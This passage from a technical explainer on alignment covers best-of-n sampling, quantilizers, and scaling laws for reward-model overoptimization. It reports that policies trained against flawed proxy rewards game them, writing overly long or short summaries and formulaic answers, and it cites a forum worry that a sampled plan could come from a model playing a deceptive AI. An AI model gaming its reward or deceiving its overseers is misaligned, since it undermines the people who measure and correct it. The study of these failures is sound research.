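| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 (92%) | 2.38 (72%) | 0.94 (100%) |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 (93%) | 3.74 (75%) | 0.98 (100%) |
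| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 (94%) | 6.49 (80%) | 1.00 (100%) |

Best-of-n is nearly optimal for win rate because best-of-n selection and win rate both depend only on how the reward ranks the responses. It does well on average reward when the top responses are about equally good, and less well when a few of them are far better than the rest.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) illustrates this with a model that gives three responses, with probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 raises the second response to about 50% and the third to only 19%, although the third is five times as good as the second. This gains 0.15 in average reward for 0.42 nats. For the same KL, the tilted policy gains 0.23 because it puts more of the added probability on the third response. In this example, best-of-n gets near the frontier only at around n = 50, by which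 point it already returns the third response most of the time.

### Tasks that a response passes or fails

Some tasks have only two outcomes, such as whether a proof is valid or whether a program passes its tests. Let p be the probability that the reference policy passes. Of the policies that always pass, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy is the reference policy restricted to its passing responses. Its KL divergence is ln(1/p) nats, which is 4.6 when p is 1% and 13.8 when p is one in a million.

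A developer can get this policy by sampling until a response passes, which takes 1/p attempts on average. Beirami and colleagues found a way to estimate the policy's KL divergence, ln(1/p), when p is unknown. If the first pass comes on attempt M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1), which equals ln(1/p) on average.

Partial success is cheaper. Raising the pass rate from p to s costs at least

s·ln(s/p) + (1−s)·ln[(1−s)/(1−p)] nats.

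| New pass rate | Cost from 1% (nats) | Cost from one in a million (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 6.21 |
| 90% | 3.82 | 12.1 |
| 100% | 4.61 | 13.8 |

Best-of-n achieves these minimum KL divergences if it breaks ties at random, because it then changes only the proportion of responses that pass. Compute limits it more than KL does, since reaching a 90% pass rate takes 230 attempts per answer when p is 1% and 2.3 million when p is one in a million.

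The KL divergence needed for an improvement therefore depends on how often the reference policy already succeeds. A budget of 4.6 nats can raise a 1% success rate to 100%. It can raise a one-in-a-million rate to at most 38%, which is still a very large increase for anyone relying on the budget to keep rare behavior rare.

### How general is the near-optimality of best-of-n?

In experiments, best-of-n often matches or beats reinforcement learning at equal KL divergence, and Yang and colleagues looked for a theoretical reason. They modeled a response as a sequence of m tokens drawn independently from one fixed distribution, with a reward equal to the sum of the tokens' rewards. They allowed a budget of δ nats per token and set n to e^(mδ). As responses get longer, the KL divergence per token between best-of-n and the tilted policy shrinks to zero. In this model the reward depends only on the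 mix of tokens, and both methods end up producing almost the same mix.

The theorem requires enormous values of n. At 0.1 nats per token, a response of 100 tokens needs about 22,000 draws, and one of 500 tokens needs more than 10^21. Real tokens also depend on the tokens before them. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* extends the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed window of earlier ones and the reward is a sum of contributions from neighboring stretches of text. Many things people care about, such as whether an argument is consistent throughout, aren't sums of local contributions.

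Yang and colleagues also ran numerical checks without these assumptions, using randomly generated reference policies and rewards. With more than 1,000 possible outcomes and n up to 1,000, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the tilted policy never exceeded 0.01 nats. With fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats. The reward was the logarithm of a probability, so it had an upper limit but could be extremely low. This resembles the hard-maximum case, so the test probably favored best-of-n.

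Mroueh bounds the divergence between best-of-n and the tilted policy for finite n and rewards between −M and M, but the bound is too loose to settle the matter. It contains the factor e^(2M/β), which grows with the budget because β has to fall. Even in the most favorable case, the bound allows a divergence of 1.3 nats at a budget of 1 nat and 16 nats at a budget of 3.

Soft best-of-n sampling has a firmer guarantee. It draws n responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the temperature, so the size of the rewards affects the choice. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence between this method and the tilted policy shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a temperature of at least 1/ln(1 + 4nε) keeps that divergence within ε nats. For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the temperature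 must be at least 0.27. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a policy tilted at that temperature is only 0.43 nats from the reference policy, so the guarantee covers gentle optimization. As the temperature approaches zero, soft best-of-n becomes ordinary best-of-n and the guarantee disappears.

Khalaf and colleagues instead choose n at random, as one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. For evenly spread rewards, their method uses at most 0.007 nats more than the tilted policy with the same average reward, while ordinary best-of-n uses up to about 0.02 nats more. They argue that assuming an even spread loses little generality, since developers can convert any reward to a percentile. But the conversion changes the goal from average reward to win rate, where best-of-n was already within a percentage point of the optimum. The conversion doesn't help with an exponential upper tail,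 where the size of the best rewards matters and best-of-n falls furthest short.

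## How closely does best-of-n approximate a quantilizer?

A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution. When q = 1/n, the quantilizer and best-of-n each cause, on average, at most n times as much harm that the reward fails to capture as the reference policy does. The quantilizer gets more reward for the same limit on this harm, but best-of-n gets more reward for the same KL divergence.

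### Taylor's proposal

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in a 2016 workshop paper. She was concerned about powerful systems whose goals leave out some of what their operators care about. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A system that maximizes expected utility takes whichever action scores highest, even one that nobody thought to forbid.

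Taylor's alternative starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, for example actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them. The quantilizer ranks these by expected utility and samples from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. At q = 1 it imitates the distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions the distribution contains. For a language model, the actions are responses and the proxy reward takes the place of utility:

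π(y) = ρ(y)/q if y is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise.

A response on the boundary gets whatever probability is left over. If rewards are continuous, nothing is left over, so every response the quantilizer can give has a density ratio of 1/q. The KL divergence is therefore exactly ln(1/q), as it is whenever the original policy is conditioned on a set of responses with total probability q.

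Now let c(y) be any harm that the proxy reward leaves out, measured as a cost that is never negative. Since no response becomes more than 1/q times as likely,

E_π[c] = Σ π(y)·c(y) ≤ Σ [ρ(y)/q]·c(y) = E_ρ[c]/q.

If the reference policy does something disastrous once in a million responses, a quantilizer with q = 1/100 does it at most once in 10,000. The designers only have to trust that the reference policy rarely causes the disaster, without knowing what it is or how to detect it.

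### Why no other policy gets more reward under this bound

Suppose a policy has to satisfy the 1/q bound for every possible cost function. These include functions that assign a cost to a single response and zero to all others, so no response can become more than 1/q times as likely. A quantilizer gets the most proxy reward under this cap, because it raises the probability of the best response to the cap, then the second best, and so on until it has used up all its probability.

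*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the theorem in terms of true reward, defined as the sum of the proxy reward and a hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive and averages at least −k under the reference policy, a quantilizer's average true reward is at least its average proxy reward minus k/q. For any other policy that gives only responses the reference policy can give, the worst case is that all the hidden harm falls on the response whose probability rose by the largest factor. The policy's average true reward is then no higher than the lower bound guaranteed for a quantilizer with the same maximum density ratio.

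The guarantee is also a guide to choosing q. Suppose proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the average hidden cost under the reference policy is 0.005. The guaranteed true reward is then 1 − q/2 − 0.005/q, which peaks at 0.90 when q = 1/10. At q = 1/100 it falls to 0.495, the same as for the reference policy.

The theorem requires a limit on hidden benefits. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses do 1,000 points of hidden good and half do 1,000 points of hidden harm. The average is zero, so the reference policy seems harmless, but the top quarter by proxy reward could consist entirely of harmful responses. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the reference policy keeps a guarantee. If only the harms are limited,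 either imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

### Best-of-n obeys the same bound

Best-of-n can return a response y only if y appears among the n draws. Each draw produces y with probability ρ(y), so y appears with probability at most n·ρ(y). The density ratio therefore never exceeds n, and the derivation of the cost bound still holds with n in place of 1/q.

A shorter argument also gives the cost bound. The winner's cost cannot exceed the total cost of all n draws, and that total averages n times the reference policy's average cost. Neither argument depends on the reward, so the bound holds for any rule that picks one of n draws, even one that deliberately picks the most harmful. It also holds when rewards tie or responses repeat.

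Best-of-n can multiply a response's probability by at most n, and it comes close to this limit when the harmful responses are rare and score highest. If the highest-scoring response has a tiny reference probability p, best-of-n returns it with probability 1 − (1−p)^n, or about n·p. In the example with evenly spread rewards, the best guarantee from best-of-n is 0.86, at n = 13, compared with 0.90 for the quantilizer.

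Both methods protect less well when selection is repeated. An agent that chooses each of ten successive actions with a q = 1/4 quantilizer, or with best-of-4, can make a particular sequence of actions 4^10 (about a million) times as likely. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers do badly. Selecting once among complete plans keeps the factor at 4, but the agent has to generate whole plans before it acts.

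### A comparison at n = 4

Best-of-4 and a quantilizer with q = 1/4 can both make a response at most 4 times as likely as under the reference policy. Best-of-4 uses four draws, and the quantilizer needs four on average if it rejects samples until one lands in the top quarter. The quantilizer's win rate against the reference policy is 1 − q/2, because its responses are spread evenly over the top fraction q and their average percentile is the midpoint of that range. The last column assumes normally distributed rewards.

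| Policy | Largest density ratio | KL (nats) | Win rate | Reward gained (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 1.03 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/4 | 4 | 1.39 | 87.5% | 1.27 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.53 | 1.9 | 0.64 | 73.5% | 0.75 |
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.40 | 90.9% | 1.54 |

If the limit is on the density ratio, the quantilizer has a win rate of 87.5% and best-of-4 has 80%. If the limit is 0.64 nats of KL divergence, best-of-4 still wins 80%, but the quantilizer must include more than half of all responses and wins only about 73.5%. The quantilizer is optimal for a capped density ratio, while best-of-n comes within a percentage point of the highest possible win rate for a given KL divergence.

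The quantilizer has a higher KL divergence than best-of-4 because it makes every response it keeps 4 times as likely. Best-of-4 does this only for the very best response, and it makes a response at the 75th percentile 1.7 times as likely. A policy with a maximum density ratio of n can have a KL divergence of at most ln n, and the quantilizer reaches this limit.

Best-of-4 returns a response from the top quarter 68% of the time, and the quantilizer would never give the other 32% of its responses. As n grows, the share of best-of-n responses that come from the top 1/n falls toward about 63%, so best-of-n does not converge to a quantilizer. Best-of-n loses to the reference policy at a rate of 1/(n+1), which for large n is almost twice the 1/(2n) rate of the quantilizer with q = 1/n.

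The two methods also carry different risks, depending on which responses are harmful. The next table shows how much each method multiplies the reference policy's rate of harm when harmful responses are spread evenly over part of the ranking.

| Location of the harmful responses | Quantilizer, q = 1/4 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% by proxy reward | 4 | 3.94 |
| Top quarter | 4 | 2.73 |
| Whole distribution | 1 | 1 |
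| Bottom half | 0 | 0.125 |

Best-of-4 is slightly safer than the quantilizer when the proxy reward favors harmful responses, though the advantage almost disappears when the harm is concentrated in the highest scores. The quantilizer is safer against ordinary bad responses because it excludes them completely.

A developer can move from best-of-n toward a quantilizer by drawing more responses, without changing the cost bound. Drawing 8 responses and returning one of the best two at random limits the density ratio to 4, as best-of-4 does, but raises the win rate from 80% to 83.3%. Drawing 40 and choosing at random among the best ten raises it to 86.6%. The KL divergence also rises, reaching 0.83 nats with 8 draws.

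### Sampling until a response passes a threshold

A developer can get an exact quantilizer with far fewer draws by setting a reward threshold and sampling until a response reaches it. Beirami and colleagues call this rewind-and-repeat. If a fraction w of the reference policy's responses reach the threshold, the accepted response is a random draw from that top fraction, so the method is a quantilizer with q = w. It takes 1/w draws on average, but the number varies. With w = 1/4, the average is 4 draws, and about one answer in 100 takes more than 16.

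Sampling from the top quarter takes four draws on average only if the developer already knows where that quarter begins, which differs from prompt to prompt. Using a single threshold for all prompts gives a different q on each. If a quarter of responses pass on an easy prompt and one in 10,000 pass on a hard one, the cost bound is 4 on the first prompt and 10,000 on the second. Keeping q fixed requires estimating a threshold for every prompt, which takes extra samples. Best-of-n needs no threshold and has the same bound on every prompt.

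Beirami and colleagues compared best-of-n with rewind-and-repeat on a toy model with three possible responses, which have probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10% from worst to best. They found that best-of-n stayed close to the highest possible win rate at each KL divergence and that rewind-and-repeat did worse. For instance, rewind-and-repeat with a threshold that rejects only the worst response gives a win rate of 65% at 0.36 nats, while best-of-3 gives 68% at 0.32 nats. Best-of-n also did better than rewind-and-repeat in a model whose responses all have low probability.

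Rewind-and-repeat uses compute more efficiently than best-of-n, with a win rate of 87.5% at four draws compared with 80% for best-of-n. Best-of-n has to generate all n responses even if the first is excellent, whereas rewind-and-repeat would stop there, leaving more draws for prompts where good responses take longer to appear. Beirami and colleagues suggest that future work could combine the two methods.

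### Building a quantilizer from a language model

LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a comment thread on Forethought's newsletter, one participant called training a quantilizer an open problem. But sampling from one is simple once a developer has found a trustworthy model, which is the hard part, and has a reward to rank its outputs.

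The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests prompting a model trained on human text to write as a good person who wants to accomplish a given task, then sampling several plans and keeping the best one. This is best-of-n, though the post treats it as a quantilizer. A single sample is about as safe and capable as a plan from a random good person. As the number of samples grows, the chosen plan gets better but less typical of the people the developer wanted to imitate. The main risk the post describes is that one of these atypical plans comes from the model playing a deceptive AI that pretends to be a brilliant and well-meaning biologist.

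Prompting for an extremely capable person has a similar drawback. It improves the plans before selection, but it also changes the reference policy, and the cost bound is relative to the policy that produced the samples. If the new prompt makes disasters ten times as common, the bound allows ten times as many.

According to the post, quantilizing may not be worth the computation. Halving q adds one bit of optimization and doubles the number of draws, so ten bits take about 1,000 draws per answer, and a developer might get more from a larger model trained for longer. One reply argues that quantilizers should instead be compared with systems that aren't generative models, and that a quantilizer is useful if it is safer than those systems when the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't require much filtering. It also suggests training a second model on the filtered outputs, so that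 answers would no longer require repeated sampling.

Carey had already tried something close to this on three simulated control tasks. He ranked human demonstrations by a flawed proxy reward and trained networks to imitate the top fraction. In one task, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy reward measured how far it leaned. Reinforcement learning on the proxy made the robot lean over and fall. On all three tasks, the quantilizers achieved more true reward than reinforcement learning.

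The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, a car that has to climb a hill and a pinball game. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. The networks only approximated true quantilizers, so these results are weak evidence about the theory, but they show that filtering by a flawed reward can fail to improve on the demonstrations.

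Another reply to the forum post claims that the guarantee fails unless each action's hidden cost has an upper limit, and the post's author is skeptical that useful limits exist. Carey's theorem requires no such limit. It holds even if a single response can be arbitrarily harmful, provided that the reference policy's average hidden cost is small and hidden benefits are limited.

Whether the guarantee justifies the loss in performance depends mostly on how often the reference policy already does well. If one plan in 100 is good enough, a quantilizer with q = 1/100 finds such plans in about 100 draws and multiplies the expected harm by at most 100. If only one in a billion is good enough, the sampling is impractical and the guarantee is useless, because a disaster that the reference policy causes once in a billion responses could then happen every time.

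## Where does true reward stop rising as KL divergence grows?

When the reward model is perfect, a larger KL budget can only help. With a proxy, gold reward usually rises at first, peaks, and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Overoptimization begins at the peak. A larger proxy or more training data moves the peak to a higher KL divergence, and reinforcement learning reaches it at a much higher divergence than best-of-n. The curves have a similar shape across experiments, and they are flat enough near the top that optimization can stop well before the peak and keep most of the gain.

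### Two formulas for the gold score

Gao and colleagues first measured these curves systematically in 2022, using models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. Their main policy had 1.2 billion parameters and could already follow instructions. They trained the proxies on 90,000 of their 100,000 labeled comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred in every pair, so the labels contained no random errors. They optimized against each proxy using best-of-n and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. In their units, the reference policy's average score is zero and gold scores have a standard deviation of 1.

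Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score then follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

The coefficients α and β are fitted separately for each method and can change with the proxy. (This β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient or temperature in earlier sections.) Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down.

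Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats, and the new scores matched the formula's predictions well. The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated from low to high divergence, but that was not a true advance prediction.

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different forms, not by deriving them from a theory. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small d. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) made the slope finite but the extrapolations substantially worse.

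### Finding the peak

At the peak, the slope of the gold score is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β ln d − β, which is zero when ln d = α/β − 1. The peak is therefore at

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold score of β·exp(α/β − 1).

With illustrative values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at 0.8 when d = 2, which is 4 nats or about n = 147. The score falls back to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million draws per answer. For reinforcement learning, if α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 0.90 when d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5, or 20 nats, and returns to zero at 148 nats.

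The real curves differed in the same direction. Reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n and used far more KL divergence, for reasons covered in the next section.

When d and the reward gain are each divided by their values at the peak, the shape of each curve does not depend on its coefficients. If x is the scaled d, the gain as a fraction of the peak gain is 2x − x² for best-of-n and x(1 − ln x) for reinforcement learning.

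| KL divergence relative to the peak | Best-of-n: share of peak gain | Reinforcement learning: share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 53% | 68% |
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

A developer who stops at a quarter of the peak's divergence gives up 25% of the possible gain with best-of-n and about 15% with reinforcement learning. Going to four times the peak's divergence loses much more. Since developers can't see the gold score in normal use, this difference is a good reason to set the divergence limit below their best guess of the peak. The low-divergence figures for reinforcement learning are the least reliable, because the formula fails near zero divergence.

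### Why the gold score falls

Gao and colleagues link α and β to two kinds of error in the proxy. The first is noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent random error. Selecting high proxy scores then favors good responses, but also responses with lucky errors. If both parts are normally distributed,

gold gain = proxy gain × Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)].

If the noise variance is half the gold variance, the gold score rises two thirds as much as the proxy score. This ratio is the same at every level of optimization, so the gold score keeps rising as long as the proxy score does. Noise of this kind can explain why α is lower for the gold score than for the proxy score, but not why the gold score eventually falls.

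The second kind of error appears on responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may score length itself. This works until the policy writes answers longer than any in the data, where extra length eventually stops helping. Gao and colleagues expect such errors to be the main reason true reward falls, and so the main reason for β. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

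This is a plausible reading of the coefficients, but they didn't vary the two kinds of error separately. Some noise distributions outside their assumptions could also make the gold score fall.

### What moves the peak

With a larger proxy reward model, true reward peaks at a larger KL divergence and reaches a higher value. For best-of-n, the coefficients α and β both change smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, the same α fits every proxy size, and β falls as the proxy grows.

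The reinforcement learning peak is very sensitive to β, because β appears in an exponent. In the example above, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106. The same change in the best-of-n example moves it from 4 nats to 7. A small error in a fitted coefficient can therefore put the predicted peak for reinforcement learning far from the actual one.

More comparisons also help, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than collecting more. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave an average validation loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

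Validation loss may not predict how much optimization a proxy can withstand. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with equal loss would be equally robust, whatever their size and data, and found weak evidence for this. But *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compared five proxies that differed only in their random seed, and the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did.

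The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, although the larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, so a trend could still appear over a wider range.

Developers can also move the peak by collecting new comparisons on the current policy's responses and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a distance d into k such rounds adds β·d·ln k to the gold score. In their formula, this makes both the peak distance and the peak score k times as large. With two rounds, the KL divergence at the peak in the example rises from 20 nats to 80. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that every round has the same coefficients and that the distances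 add up, and it must break down for large k.

### Training directly on preferences

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO). A tilted policy's log ratios to the reference policy match the rewards, up to a scale factor and a constant for each prompt, so DPO uses the policy's own log ratios in place of reward scores. It trains the policy to give preferred responses higher log ratios than rejected ones, without generating new responses during training.

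Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in direct alignment algorithms, where one might expect less overoptimization because there is no separate proxy for the policy to exploit. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, they trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven penalty strengths for each method and size. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones on 256 prompts, and each model's win rate served as its gold score.

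With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Most runs with a loose penalty did best within the first quarter of a single pass over the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or no decline with IPO.

The formula d(α − β ln d), where d is the square root of KL divergence, fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the best-of-n form, fitted about as well as the logarithmic formula. The results support a win rate that rises and then falls as d grows, but they don't show which of these two formulas is right. With 256 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so similar curves are hard to tell apart.

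Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how few responses the data covers. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contains one comparison preferring A to B and another preferring B to A. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the new policy also gives them equal probability. The new policy can give them 50% each, or 1% each and the remaining 98% to C, which is in neither comparison. In a small simulated task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

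This may also be why model size mattered here, unlike in Gao and colleagues' comparison of two policies. In direct training, the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is a larger proxy too.

### How much data does a larger budget need?

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the coefficients change with the amount of data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain in gold reward grows like

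√min(log M, K).

At small budgets, the gain grows with √K, just as the upper bound for a perfect reward model does. Once K reaches roughly log M, a larger budget helps only if the developer also collects more data.

The law comes from a simplified model in which each possible response has its own normally distributed gold reward, with standard deviation σ, and each response is a suitable answer to a random fraction p of prompts. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average no more than 2pM of these suit a new prompt. The data contains no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those it knows about. Even if it knew their exact rewards, the expected gain would be at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). Combined with the usual limit on reward for a given KL divergence, this gives

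gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to this limit. They take about √(2M) responses and use the M comparisons to compare every pair, which gives a complete ranking. Selecting from that ranking gains about σ√(2·min{K, ln(p√(2M))}) when K and p√(2M) are large. Because ln √M is half of ln M, this gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit. It grows the same way when the labels are noisy.

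Suppose p is 1/100. The data limit is then equivalent to 2.6 nats with 600 comparisons and 8.7 nats with 300,000, so 500 times as much data supports only about 6 more nats. Each doubling of the data adds at most 0.69 nats. Doubling n in best-of-n adds about as much KL divergence, so the number of draws worth making grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. These limits can't be applied directly, because p is a stylized quantity that nobody has measured for a real dataset.

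The model predicts that gold reward plateaus as KL divergence grows. The proof uses the best possible proxy, which scores each response at its expected gold reward given the data. Optimizing this proxy never lowers expected gold reward. Real reward models predict gold reward less accurately from the same data, so optimizing them may cause gold reward to peak before the predicted plateau would begin.

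To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of responses from a 4-billion-parameter model. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score for each proxy. They also reweighted the same responses to imitate the tilted policy. The next table shows how much of the variation in peak gold score (R²) different functions of M explain.

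| Proxy and labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The peak clearly grows much more slowly than the amount of data, or even its square root. The evidence that it grows as √log M rather than log M is weaker. With exact labels, √log M fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies, but for the smallest proxy the two functions fitted about equally well, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. Each fit has only ten points, and over this range of M, √log M is so nearly linear in log M (R² of about 0.998) that the two are very hard to tell apart.

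The experiment also leaves the budget half of the law largely untested. Aouad and colleagues fitted the peak's height as a function of M, but not its location in nats, so their advice to set K in proportion to log M rests on the theory. They trained no policy, and selecting from or reweighting a fixed pool of 8,192 responses cannot produce a KL divergence above about 9 nats. It is unknown whether the law holds for reinforcement learning, which often reaches much larger divergences.

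The larger datasets in this experiment also had more prompts. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. Part of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts, and 300,000 comparisons on two prompts might have helped far less.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results. If the models make different mistakes, a bad response that one scores too highly may still get low scores from the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested ensembles of five proxy reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. The researchers mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between human raters.

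"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" compares three ways of combining scores from several reward models: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty from the average when the models disagree. With noisy labels, best-of-n still overoptimized against the average. It did not overoptimize against the lowest score or the penalized average, even at n = 12,500, where the KL divergence is 8.4 nats. All three methods improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with exact labels and 75% with noisy ones. Four or five models gave most of the benefit.

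True reward may still peak beyond 8.4 nats. Without label noise, overoptimization was hard to observe up to that point, even with a single proxy. In reinforcement learning, which reached much higher KL divergence, ensembles reduced the decline in true reward but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

Training and running five reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead used one model with three output layers and got gold scores similar to those from three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other designs that need less compute, including small trainable add-ons to a shared model and averaging the weights of several reward models into one.

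Ensembles help less when their members make the same mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each into five reward models for each of three tasks. The 25 reward models for a given task and size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time on both summarization and helpfulness.

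Ensembles of reward models that differed in pretraining were more robust than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds beat single reward models, but neither eliminated reward hacking. Policies that Eisenstein and colleagues trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. All members of an ensemble tended to reward these habits, so combining their scores didn't help.

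### When the gold standard is itself a model

Most of these peaks are in another model's score. If that model shares the proxy's errors, its score will not reflect some of the damage, and the peak will appear at a higher KL divergence than the true one. Eisenstein and colleagues found direct evidence of shared errors. Reward models built from the same pretrained model as the proxy scored the proxy's chosen responses higher than reward models with different pretraining did. They also worried that their larger evaluation model might share the proxies' errors because it was trained on the same data, so they added a second judge that was not trained on that data.

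Gao and colleagues' gold model and proxies all came from the GPT-3 family. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reproduced the general pattern with openly available proxies and a gold model from a different project. The rise and fall in true reward is therefore unlikely to be specific to one model family, though the location of the peak could still depend on how closely the proxy and gold models are related.

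A gold model can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues give an example of best-of-n with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the selected answer is "A sponge", which gets a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it is an answer about a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, the selected answer describes a pothole as a structural vulnerability that lets water in and damages vehicles, and it gets a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer. Results for single questions are noisy, but errors like this don't necessarily average out, especially if the gold model consistently scores some style of answer higher.

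People sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right, and even a gold model that predicted their choices perfectly would score that answer higher. The quality people actually want therefore probably peaks at a lower KL divergence than the measured gold score does.

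## Why does reinforcement learning use more KL divergence than best-of-n?

Best-of-n changes the probability of a response only according to its reward. Reinforcement learning also changes behavior that has no effect on the reward, such as which of two equally good phrases the model uses, and each of these changes adds to the KL divergence. A trained policy can therefore be much further from the reference policy than a best-of-n policy with the same reward. Better training methods can avoid some of this extra divergence, but there is little good evidence on how much.

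### Comparing the methods at equal KL and at equal reward

At the same KL divergence, the policies that Gao and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning gained less reward than best-of-n and also showed less overoptimization.

Using more KL divergence doesn't make reinforcement learning more robust to a flawed reward model. If only a tenth of a policy's divergence affects the reward, then at 40 nats the policy has optimized the reward only as much as 4 nats allow, which is why it overoptimizes less.

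Gao and colleagues also compared the methods at equal proxy reward and found them much more alike. Early in optimization, reinforcement learning needed a higher proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward later peaked at a higher value. Wasted KL divergence can't explain the higher peak, because it would move the peak to a larger KL divergence without changing its height. The two methods must also differ in which high-scoring responses they favor.

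"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" concludes that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimize, although it gives clean trends within one method. A developer who finds that best-of-n starts to overoptimize at 6 nats therefore still knows little about where reinforcement learning will start to overoptimize.

### Changes that do not affect the reward

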